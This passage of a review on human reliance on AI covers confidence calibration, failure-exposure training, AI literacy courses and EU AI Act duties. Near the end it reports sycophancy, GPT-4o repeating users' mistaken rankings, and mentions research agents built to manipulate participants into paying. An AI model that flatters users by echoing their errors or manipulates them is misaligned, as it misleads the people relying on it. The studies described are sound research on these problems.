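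Developers can also train an agent's self-assessment directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the outcome of its task. Its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its confidence at the first step already indicated which tasks it was likely to fail. Its confidence was less reliable for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. It would therefore help the bookkeeper decide which jobs to hand over, but would be less useful for deciding whether to accept a particular result.

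### Whether a correction carries over to other tasks

If the bookkeeper has learned that the program's "90%" means 70% on invoices, she may apply the same discount when it starts to check payroll. This works only if the program is equally overconfident about payroll. Suppose it is right on 90% of the payroll entries to which it gives 90% confidence, and she is right on 80% of them alone, as she was on the invoices. If she discounts its confidence to 70% and keeps her own answers, she loses ten percentage points of accuracy, as much as the discount gained her on the invoices.

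A model's bias sometimes stays much the same between similar tasks. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, each model's overconfidence differed by only two or three points between the two sets of computer tasks. Across less similar tasks, the bias can change a lot. Sánchez also gave most of the models questions about charts. GPT-5.6-sol reported 97.9% confidence on these and was right 97.1% of the time, but almost the same confidence was about 16 points too high for documents. Fable 5 was right equally often on the charts but reported only 89.3% confidence. Someone who learned from the charts to add eight points to Fable 5's confidence would have made it less accurate on the documents.

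Difficulty can have a similar effect within one kind of task. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own ability with their accuracy. A GPT model's ratings were almost exactly right on standard questions but 43 points too high on hard ones. A Claude model's ratings were 8 points too low on the standard questions and 17 too high on the hard ones, so a user would have had to adjust them upward for the first set and downward for the second. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' probability estimates often ran consistently too high or too low within a subject area, which makes them correctable there. But performance varied widely between different predictions from the same dataset, so a shared subject is weak evidence that two tasks are alike.

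Li and Steyvers did not test whether people would carry a correction over from one subject to another, and neither did the other experiments described here. Research on general distrust suggests that people may carry over too much. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Kelly and colleagues' trivia players expected an AI's performance to vary less across subjects than a person's. People with that expectation may likewise apply a discount learned on invoices to subjects where it is wrong.

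Switching machines creates the same risk. On a user authentication task from Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A trainer who wants people to use such numbers would have to show them results from the machine they will use, separately for each kind of work, with enough hard cases to reveal whether the bias changes.

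## Practising with a machine that makes mistakes

The lessons so far give trainees information, such as a list of a program's weak spots or a record of how far to discount its confidence. The National Academies committee also wanted teams to practise with an AI that is sometimes wrong. In *failure-exposure training*, an instructor makes the machine fail during practice, and trainees have to notice and deal with it. For the bookkeeper, this could be a practice batch in which the program gives a confident "yes" to a private dinner.

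### Hearing about failures and meeting them

Most people who use an AI system have heard that it makes mistakes, but a general warning doesn't show them which answers are wrong or how to find out. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source of information but did not make specific AI-generated falsehoods less influential.

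Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, use two feedback loops to explain how experience with a machine affects its users. When the machine gives good advice, the user trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. While the machine stays reliable, skipping the checks does no harm, so the habit strengthens. A failure lowers trust and brings the checks back. They expected this second loop to be much stronger, because earlier experiments had found that a single failure could reduce trust considerably. Practice without failures sets off only the first loop, while a staged failure sets off the second and also makes trainees carry out the checks on a case where the result matters.

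People can do badly when an AI system makes mistakes after an error-free start. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. But every radiologist had the error-free start, so the study can't show how much of the drop in accuracy that start caused.

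Trainees also learn little from an AI's wrong answers in practice if they never find out that the answers were wrong. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Participants did not learn the true diagnoses, and their trust did not become better calibrated with practice. Showing some of them examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both beforehand did not reliably help. One further group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could change the AI's answer. Only this demonstration reliably improved calibration, and only in people's ratings of individual predictions. The study measured what people said about the predictions and did not test whether they would have relied on them.

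### The process-control experiments

The main experiments on failure exposure used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Software keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within range, but occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, identifies the fault and recommends a repair. The operator, who also has two side tasks to do, can check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, each of which stays visible for ten seconds.

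Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. On another day they practised with a diagnostic aid, after being warned that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they knew about both.

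Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
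| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups had only about a dozen people each, but the difference at the first missed alarm was too large to be due to chance. By the second, it had almost disappeared, because the warned group had learned from one real failure roughly what the others had learned from practice. On this measure, the benefit of the training was that people caught the first failure, which matters much more when an undetected fault can suffocate a crew than when it only causes a delay.

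Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students and an aid that also carried out the repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. All of them then saw five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many accepted this final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
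|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference in totals is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that an early failure still prevents errors two hours later.

The evidence for a lasting change in checking is better. Over the four half-hour blocks of the longer sessions, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The first group's trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking even after it had. Researchers relying only on a trust questionnaire would therefore have concluded that the effect of the failure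 was fading, although the students' behaviour had hardly changed.

These results support the second feedback loop better than the first. Students without an early failure came to trust the aid more over the first three blocks. But checking did not fall significantly in either experiment as correct diagnoses accumulated, and people who had seen 20 of them made no more errors than people who had seen five. In a separate experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues did find that people stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, though they still opened more than 90% of the essential ones. The researchers caution that habits which take months or years to form at work had only a few hours to form in the laboratory.

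Checking did not always help. Of the 11 people who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what those readings had shown, four of the five could not answer correctly. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An instructor who only counted checks would have passed these trainees, so asking trainees to state what each reading shows before they accept an answer would be safer.

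### Failures that trainees have not practised

In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, practice with missed alarms made people watch for missed alarms, but it didn't make them check diagnoses more thoroughly or reject the wrong one more often. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had used wrong diagnoses in practice instead. According to Bahner and colleagues, those trainees then checked diagnoses more carefully but paid no more attention to the system while the aid was silent. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that experiencing occasional failures in training reduced insufficient checking but didn't eliminate it. About 21% of their participants still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

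In a later experiment, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system and were tested a week later. During training, the automation was fully reliable for some people, sometimes missed faults for others, and sometimes misdiagnosed faults for the rest. In the test, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. People who had practised with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, so again what they had learned from one kind of failure did not carry over to the other. The training also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

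Bahner and colleagues see an advantage in such narrow learning. A person who stops trusting one function can keep using another that works well, as someone with calibrated expectations should. An earlier study by Muir and Moray found that distrust spreads from one function to another, which would make staged failures more harmful.

The disadvantage is that instructors have to stage every important kind of failure. If the bookkeeper's program both flags doubtful invoices and proposes answers, and she practises only with wrong answers, she may learn to question the answers but still never open the invoices it hasn't flagged. Instructors also can't stage a failure that nobody has thought of. A language model can invent a source, get a sum wrong or leave out a condition. We can't tell from the process-control experiments whether a user who has caught one of these errors would look harder for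 the others.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own examination of the evidence, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, since in every experiment some trained people still made errors. But they also showed that training could reduce particular errors, and Manzey's 2012 paper recommends considering experience of failures when designing operator training.

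### Practice with AI teammates and chatbots

The process-control aids were simple by present standards, and researchers have rarely repeated these experiments with newer systems. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of introducing people to an AI partner, but without staged failures. Sixty students and staff at a US university, nearly all experienced video-game players, each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one controlled by software. Each pair had four minutes per round to identify targets and any weapons the targets carried. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, and the software's aircraft could take more damage than the human's.

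Twenty people read a six-page document about the agent's rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 had a practice round with the agent, where they could try out commands without risk. The remaining 20 learned the commands and practised without the agent.

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz on the agent's behaviour (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1295 | 253 | 1.84 |
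| Neither | 1275 | 236 | 1.50 |

Neither the scores nor the quiz results differed significantly. But the groups were small and the scores varied widely, so the study could have reliably detected only a difference of about 200 points or more. It does not rule out a moderate benefit.

The introductions did change how people played. The two groups that received an introduction sent the sturdier aircraft to identify weapons more often than the third group, especially in the first two rounds. The third group moved towards the same strategy later. People who had read the document tended to leave all the dangerous work to the agent. This kept their scores steady, but they missed the bonus for finishing early, which the agent could not earn alone. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent choose its own targets. Several people in the other groups avoided that setting because they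 didn't understand it and would not risk trying it in a round that counted.

Practice without failures thus made people more willing to hand over control, which is useful when their partner is reliable but dangerous otherwise. This agent followed fixed rules, so its behaviour was easier to learn than a language model's. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration, but they did not test the combination or include a separate group for free exploration.

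Medical schools have begun to use chatbots in practice sessions. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a diagnostic case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy rose overall, most among students who had started badly. It improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the 94 students whose accuracy stayed the same. Students seemed to notice that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved.

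The lecture evidently didn't protect the 26, but the study had no group that missed it, so it is unclear whether more would have gone wrong without it. If the session ended there, the 65 would have learned to follow the chatbot, and the 26 might have too, because they did not know it had misled them. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers discuss the case with students afterwards. That discussion could serve the same purpose as the experimenter's feedback in the spacecraft simulation, but the study did not test students on a later case.

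A randomised trial by Teng and others came closer to staging errors. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes the trial as simulating exposure to plausible-sounding language-model errors among 111 students who had not yet started clinical work, to find out how easily the errors misled them. But researchers have done little to test whether meeting language-model errors in practice sessions would protect students later.

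### How often the machine should fail in practice

If practice copies the failure rate at work, many trainees will never see a failure. Let q be the share of cases on which the machine fails and n the number of practice cases. The chance that a trainee sees no failure is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a program gets one invoice in 100 wrong, about 61% of trainees would encounter no program errors in 50 practice invoices. Each trainee would need about 300 invoices for 95% of them to encounter at least one error. Instructors who want everyone to encounter a rare failure therefore have to make it more common in training than it is in real use.

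The danger is that trainees will then expect too many failures at work. Suppose that a check takes c minutes and catches a share d of the machine's errors, and that each uncaught error costs L minutes to put right later. Checking every case saves time only if

q × d × L > c.

If a check takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors, and an uncaught error adds an hour of work, checking saves time overall when the program is wrong on more than 3.7% of invoices. At a practice error rate of 20%, the bookkeeper would be right to check everything. If the real rate is 1%, checking every invoice takes her 200 minutes per 100 invoices and saves 54.

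If an uncaught error wastes ten hours instead, checking saves time on average at any error rate above about 0.4%. She should then check everything at either rate, so the exaggerated rate does no harm. Frequent failures during practice are therefore least troublesome in jobs where a mistake is very serious, including the military and industrial jobs that failure-exposure training was designed for.

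The experiments only partly show how often a machine should fail during practice. Bahner and colleagues' aid failed on 20% of faults during practice and 21% in the test, so their experiment did not examine what happens when failures are common during practice but rare at work. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, a single failure kept people checking through 20 correct diagnoses, which suggests that trainees may not need many failures.

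There is also a practical upper limit on how often the machine can fail during training. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) cites an analysis of many earlier studies which found that automation less than 70% reliable is worse than none. If a machine fails on more than three practice cases in ten, a sensible trainee may stop using it.

An instructor could use a high failure rate to teach people what failures look like and then tell them the real rate. But Behzad and colleagues found that telling people only a model's overall accuracy did little to improve their decisions, so a few unannounced failures in a longer, mostly correct batch may work better. None of these experiments compared the two approaches.

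### Whether early failures lead to under-reliance

A machine that fails in its first few cases may make a lasting bad impression. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Dietvorst and others in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperformed humans. It also cites Nourani and others, who found that people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

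Their own experiment, with 2,784 participants, found neither effect. Participants checked emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports against the original tables, and could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. The first three of the ten figures were either all correct or all wrong. According to the published version of *Bias in the Loop*, this made no meaningful difference to performance. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, mattered more, and sceptics caught more errors. A study described in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* likewise found that the order of correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones.

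These results seem to conflict with the spacecraft simulation, where one early failure changed how people checked. One possible reason is that failures in the simulation were hard to overlook, because a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. Someone who accepted three wrong figures from a company report may not have known of any error. Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to type in the correct value each time. If reporting failures during practice means extra work, trainees may learn not to report them.

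Lower trust is probably less likely to become under-reliance when people can check the machine's answer. In the spacecraft simulation, operators who distrusted a diagnosis could usually check it against the readings and accept it if it was correct. The people judging city photographs for Li, Yang and colleagues had nothing similar to consult, and their distrust led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Staged failures are therefore safer in jobs where trainees can also learn how to check the machine's answers. The bookkeeper can look up the tax rule, but a radiologist may have only her own reading of the image to compare with the machine's.

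Explaining a staged failure may also limit the loss of trust. Balfe and colleagues cite earlier findings that people kept trusting and using automation if they knew why it might err, and that people with the highest expectations lost the most trust when it failed. In their own study of experienced British railway signallers, understanding the automation was the strongest dimension of trust, whereas laboratory studies had usually put reliability first. The signallers knew their dependable system well, so the finding may not apply to newcomers. But an instructor who stages a failure knows what caused it and can tell trainees straight away, which is seldom possible when a machine fails at work.

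## General instruction about AI

From failure patterns, confidence corrections and staged failures, people learn about one particular system. Schools, employers and governments also offer instruction about AI in general, usually called *AI literacy*. A typical course explains how AI systems produce their answers, why they make mistakes and how to use them sensibly. A two-hour class on chatbots counts as general instruction, but a morning spent on last year's invoices with the bookkeeper's own program does not, because it covers only that program.

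One general course on AI can serve people who use many different systems. Nobody has to collect data on each system's errors, and a software update doesn't make the whole course obsolete. But the teacher may never have seen a bookkeeper's program, and so can't tell her that it does well on routine invoices and badly on unusual ones.

### Caution and selectivity

Suppose the bookkeeper leaves a course believing that AI programs make more mistakes than she had thought. On 600 of the 1,600 invoices from the first section, only one of the two was right, the bookkeeper on 300 and the program on the other 300. Before the course, she switches to the program's answer on 80% of these 600 invoices, whether or not the program is right, and after the course she switches on 40%.

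She now accepts the program's answer on 120 of the 300 invoices where only she was right, down from 240. She also accepts it on 120 of the 300 where only the program was right, again down from 240. A researcher who counted only the first kind of error would call the course a success, although her accuracy stayed at 75%.

When someone switches equally often whether the machine is right or wrong, a change in her trust alters accuracy by

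change in accuracy = Δs × (d_M − d_H),

where Δs is the change in her switching rate, d_M is the share of all cases on which only the machine is right, and d_H is the share on which only she is right. In the example the two shares are equal, so the change is zero. With the stronger program described earlier, which was right on 92% of invoices overall, d_M is 23% and d_H is 6% if the errors are independent. The same fall of 40 points in her switching rate would then cost her 6.8 points of accuracy, and a course that raised her trust by as much would gain her 6.8. The teacher of a general course doesn't know which program each student will use, and a warning that suits users of a weak program will harm users of a strong one.

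General instruction can still make people more selective about which answers they trust. It can teach facts that hold for many systems. For example, language models write just as fluently when they are wrong, and people who know this can stop treating fluency as a sign of accuracy. It can also teach ways of checking an answer, which may work on a system the teacher has never seen. But the facts can go out of date. A warning about school mathematics that suited GPT-3.5 would have produced mostly false alarms with GPT-4o.

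### Physicians who had taken a course

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how people with general training handle wrong advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. A randomly chosen half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

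Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They looked at the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
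| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Only three of the six cases had flawed advice, so a 14-point difference across all six would mean a difference of about 28 points on those three, if the groups did equally well on the rest. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger still, because consulting GPT-4o was optional and only about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A model that made such errors in one case out of 20 would lower the average by only about 1.4 points if each error did as much harm, but physicians might be less watchful when errors are that rare.

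The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because both groups had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points, or fewer, or the same. The trial also had no group working without GPT-4o, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit the other group got from right advice.

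The errors might also have lowered the scores as much if they had come from a colleague's note or a textbook instead of an AI. The term "automation bias" implies that people defer to machines in particular. Qazi and colleagues did not test this, because they compared right and wrong advice from a single source. To test it, researchers would have to give some physicians the same errors and attribute them to a person.

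The distinction affects which training to choose. If physicians go wrong because any plausible suggestion draws their attention away from other diagnoses, lessons on how language models work may help them less than practice in testing a diagnosis against the evidence. The harm to patients would be the same under either explanation, and a hospital would still want to know how often its AI system makes such suggestions.

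To measure the course's effect, researchers would need to give both right and wrong advice to trained and untrained physicians. The course would have made physicians more selective if it reduced the damage from wrong advice without reducing the benefit of right advice. Other trials also lack an untrained group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* starts from the question of whether training improves diagnosis when physicians have access to a model, but all 60 of its participants had received AI training, as had all 72 in a later trial of behavioural nudges by Qazi's group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that language models may help doctors more when combined with AI-literacy training. That is plausible, but trials in which everyone is trained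 can't separate the effect of the training from that of the model.

### Learning how language models are made

Some courses try to improve people's judgement by explaining where a model's answers come from. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. They then answer questions by imitating example answers. Finally, they choose which of two acceptable answers a scoring system rates higher, which mimics how developers use human feedback to shape a model's behaviour. A wrong choice worsens their on-screen score, and a short explanation follows each question.

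The researchers randomly assigned 274 adults in the United States to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three persuasive AI agents. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, and the second tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose a hotel and steered them towards options it labelled as featured.

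The tutorial group rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 versus 51.4 out of 70). The scores measure what people thought they knew and could do, so they are weak evidence of actual learning.

Trust in AI, rated on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.13 to 4.70 in the tutorial group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the video group. The two drops didn't differ significantly. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell in both groups because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. If so, a history video lowered trust about as much as a detailed lesson on how models learn. But the study had no group without a lesson, so the researchers couldn't rule out that people gave lower ratings just because they were asked a second time.

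The tutorial group had 42% lower odds of doing what the agent wanted (p = 0.045; 95% confidence interval, 4% to 65% lower). Compliance was lower in all three situations, whether the request was malicious or for a well-known charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to make people more resistant to legitimate persuasion as well as manipulation.

Some results suggest a more selective response. Among people who agreed to pay, those in the tutorial group gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average, against $62.54) and less to the malicious agent ($43.18 against $60.82). However, the paper reports no significance test for these amounts, and only about a third of the people in the video group who met the malicious agent paid anything, so the averages are based on few people. Participants also knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

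The resistance may not have come from understanding how models are made. Neither self-rated literacy nor trust predicted who gave in. The tutorial also contained examples of manipulation and had people produce persuasive messages, so it may have worked as a lesson in persuasion. Giving the other group the same examples without the role-play would have made the comparison fairer, and the researchers recommend a more closely matched control.

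The experiment can't show whether reliance improved, because its requests, such as donating to a charity, had no right answer. Giving a similar tutorial before a task with known answers, such as diagnosis, would show whether people who understand next-word prediction are better at spotting false answers.

### Teaching habits of use

Other courses spend more time on how to use a chatbot. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 in a French school. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop that explained how language models generate text and why they can be wrong. In small groups, these pupils then predicted whether a given *prompt* (the text a user types into the model) would produce a satisfactory answer. They tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

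Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who hadn't attended the workshop each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which the pupils could use or replace with their own. Three of the prompts were complete. Unknown to the pupils, the other three lacked information that the chatbot needed, so its answers were likely to be vague or incomplete.

| Measure | No workshop | Workshop |
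|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted complete prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The clearest effect was on follow-up questions, which the workshop group asked about twice as often when they had started from a poor prompt. Workshop pupils also accepted fewer prompts of both kinds, which may partly reflect general caution. The difference was larger for incomplete prompts, but there was no clear evidence that the workshop's effect depended on the kind of prompt (p = 0.228). On a separate measure, workshop pupils were better at telling the two kinds apart, but not significantly.

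The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are better evidence of selectivity. Both groups were more accurate when the prompt was complete, but the effect was significantly larger in the workshop group. Clerc and colleagues conclude that the workshop made pupils' judgements more accurate. They didn't collect the conversations, to protect privacy, so the analysis is based on whether the prompt was complete rather than on what each pupil's chatbot wrote.

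The workshop also seems to have helped pupils replace what they rejected. Pupils without the workshop scored 4.3 points lower on average when they discarded a complete prompt than when they accepted one, while workshop pupils scored 1.6 points higher. As with the exam questions in the onboarding experiments, rejecting the machine's contribution helps only if the person has something better to replace it with.

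The researchers didn't test what pupils had learned about language models. They asked the workshop group about trust and other attitudes before and after the workshop, and no single attitude changed significantly once they corrected for the number of comparisons. Pupils' answers to the questionnaire also didn't predict how well they did (r = 0.01). The workshop changed pupils' behaviour but hardly changed their reported attitudes, so a school that evaluated it by questionnaire would have missed most of its effect. In contrast, Li, Yang and colleagues found with city photographs that training made people notice an AI's bias but didn't significantly improve their decisions.

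The workshop may not explain the better final scores of the pupils who attended it. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the two groups may have differed in science ability from the start. In addition, twenty-seven pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, their absence would have raised the workshop group's average.

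The test was also narrow. Noticing that a prompt leaves something out is different from noticing that a complete and confident answer is false, and the researchers didn't try to teach pupils to check facts against other sources. They describe existing school studies as often exploratory, small or lacking comparison groups. They also cite an earlier school study by Puppart and Aru, in which a short literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. The two studies' results are compatible if it is easier for short lessons to teach pupils to keep asking questions than to recognise falsehoods.

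How people word a question can also affect whether the AI's answer is right. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If the bookkeeper tells a chatbot that she thinks a client dinner is deductible and it agrees, its answer may only repeat hers. In Kong and colleagues' terms, its evidence then overlaps heavily with hers. She may reduce the overlap by asking the question without giving her view.

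Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene tested advice of this kind on 60 adults with little experience of chatbots (*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, 2026). In each of four exercises, participants first ranked items for an imagined survival situation themselves, then discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. Between the second and third exercises, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that also warned about sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them five general tips on writing clear prompts. The other 32 got more information on how to notice a model's agreement and their own bias, along with five specific strategies, including leaving their assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

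Participants' mistakes carried over into the model's advice. Their first rankings included an average of 2.2 items that were not among the experts' choices, and each additional such item predicted about 0.26 more of them in GPT-4o's recommendations. When the model repeated more of a person's mistakes, that person's final ranking tended to be worse.

After the specific training, the odds that GPT-4o would put a participant's wrong item in exactly the same position fell by about 74% relative to the group given general tips. But GPT-4o was no less likely to include the wrong item somewhere in its advice (p = 0.71), and the training made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's final rankings. Part of the improvement may also be a return to normal, because before the training, the model's ordering of wrong items was closer to the user's in the specific-training group than in the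 general-tips group.

Koyuturk and colleagues don't report testing participants' knowledge or measuring their trust, so they can show changes only in the conversations. Their comparison also provides little evidence about general instruction, since both groups received it. Final accuracy didn't rise significantly after the videos in either case, but with 60 people the study could easily have missed a modest gain. The researchers conclude that literacy and prompting advice may not be enough, and that developers need to change the systems as well.

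### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has included a duty on AI literacy since February 2025. The duty covers companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers. For example, a firm in the EU that gives its bookkeeper an AI program is a deployer.

The original Article 4 required these organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, weakened this requirement. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI systems for them. They must take account of these people's knowledge and experience, the context in which they will use the systems, and the people the systems will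 affect. They don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

Lawmakers made the change because organisations had reported that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of provider and deployer, and because data indicated that it created an extra burden, especially for smaller firms. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the revised duty as an "obligation of means", which is a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. Literacy measures are still compulsory. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

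Article 4 does not require training on the particular system a person uses, although its reference to context points in that direction. The Commission's 2025 guidance, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, set no fixed curriculum, but it expected organisations to give people a general understanding of AI and to consider the risks of the systems they use. To help with compliance, AI Campus, in *EU AI Act* (2026), offers an introductory course on AI and another on the Act, but a bookkeeper could not learn from either course which invoices her program gets wrong.

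The Act imposes a separate, stricter duty for *high-risk* systems. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, which may be high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows the same wording in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, so the amendment did not change it. The bookkeeper's program would probably not count as high-risk.

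But the amendment did postpone this duty to give overseers the necessary training, though the literacy duty already applies. The training duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they use comply.

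A less prominent change could give trainers better material. When another company takes over as the legal provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must now tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Onboarding by failure pattern depends on this information. However, this duty only covers information passed between providers and doesn't require either of them to turn it into lessons for users.

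Neither article requires proof that training works. The Commission's 2025 guidance did not require certificates, and Inside Privacy's summary of it mentions internal records of training. Burges Salmon's *AI literacy* and Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* report that organisations need not measure what employees know, though Burges Salmon notes that the guidance considered such measurement potentially useful. The guidance predates the amendment to Article 4, but the new version requires less than the old one, so it gives no reason to expect a stricter test.

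Article 26 sets a higher standard by requiring overseers to have the necessary competence, but it doesn't name a test of competence or an acceptable rate of missed errors. IAPP describes documentation of human oversight as a common gap, with some teams treating an organisational chart as sufficient. Course dates and job descriptions would show who had been trained and what authority they had, but to find out whether overseers can tell good outputs from bad ones, the organisation would have to give them some of each and record which they accept.

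## Training the machine as well as the person

A general course, a list of failure patterns or a practice batch with staged errors trains the bookkeeper but doesn't change her program. Co-training changes both. Engineers can change what the program does, for example by having it leave client dinners to her. They can change what it reports about itself, such as the confidence it shows beside an answer. They can also improve its *model of the person*, its estimate of what she will do next, so that it can plan around her.

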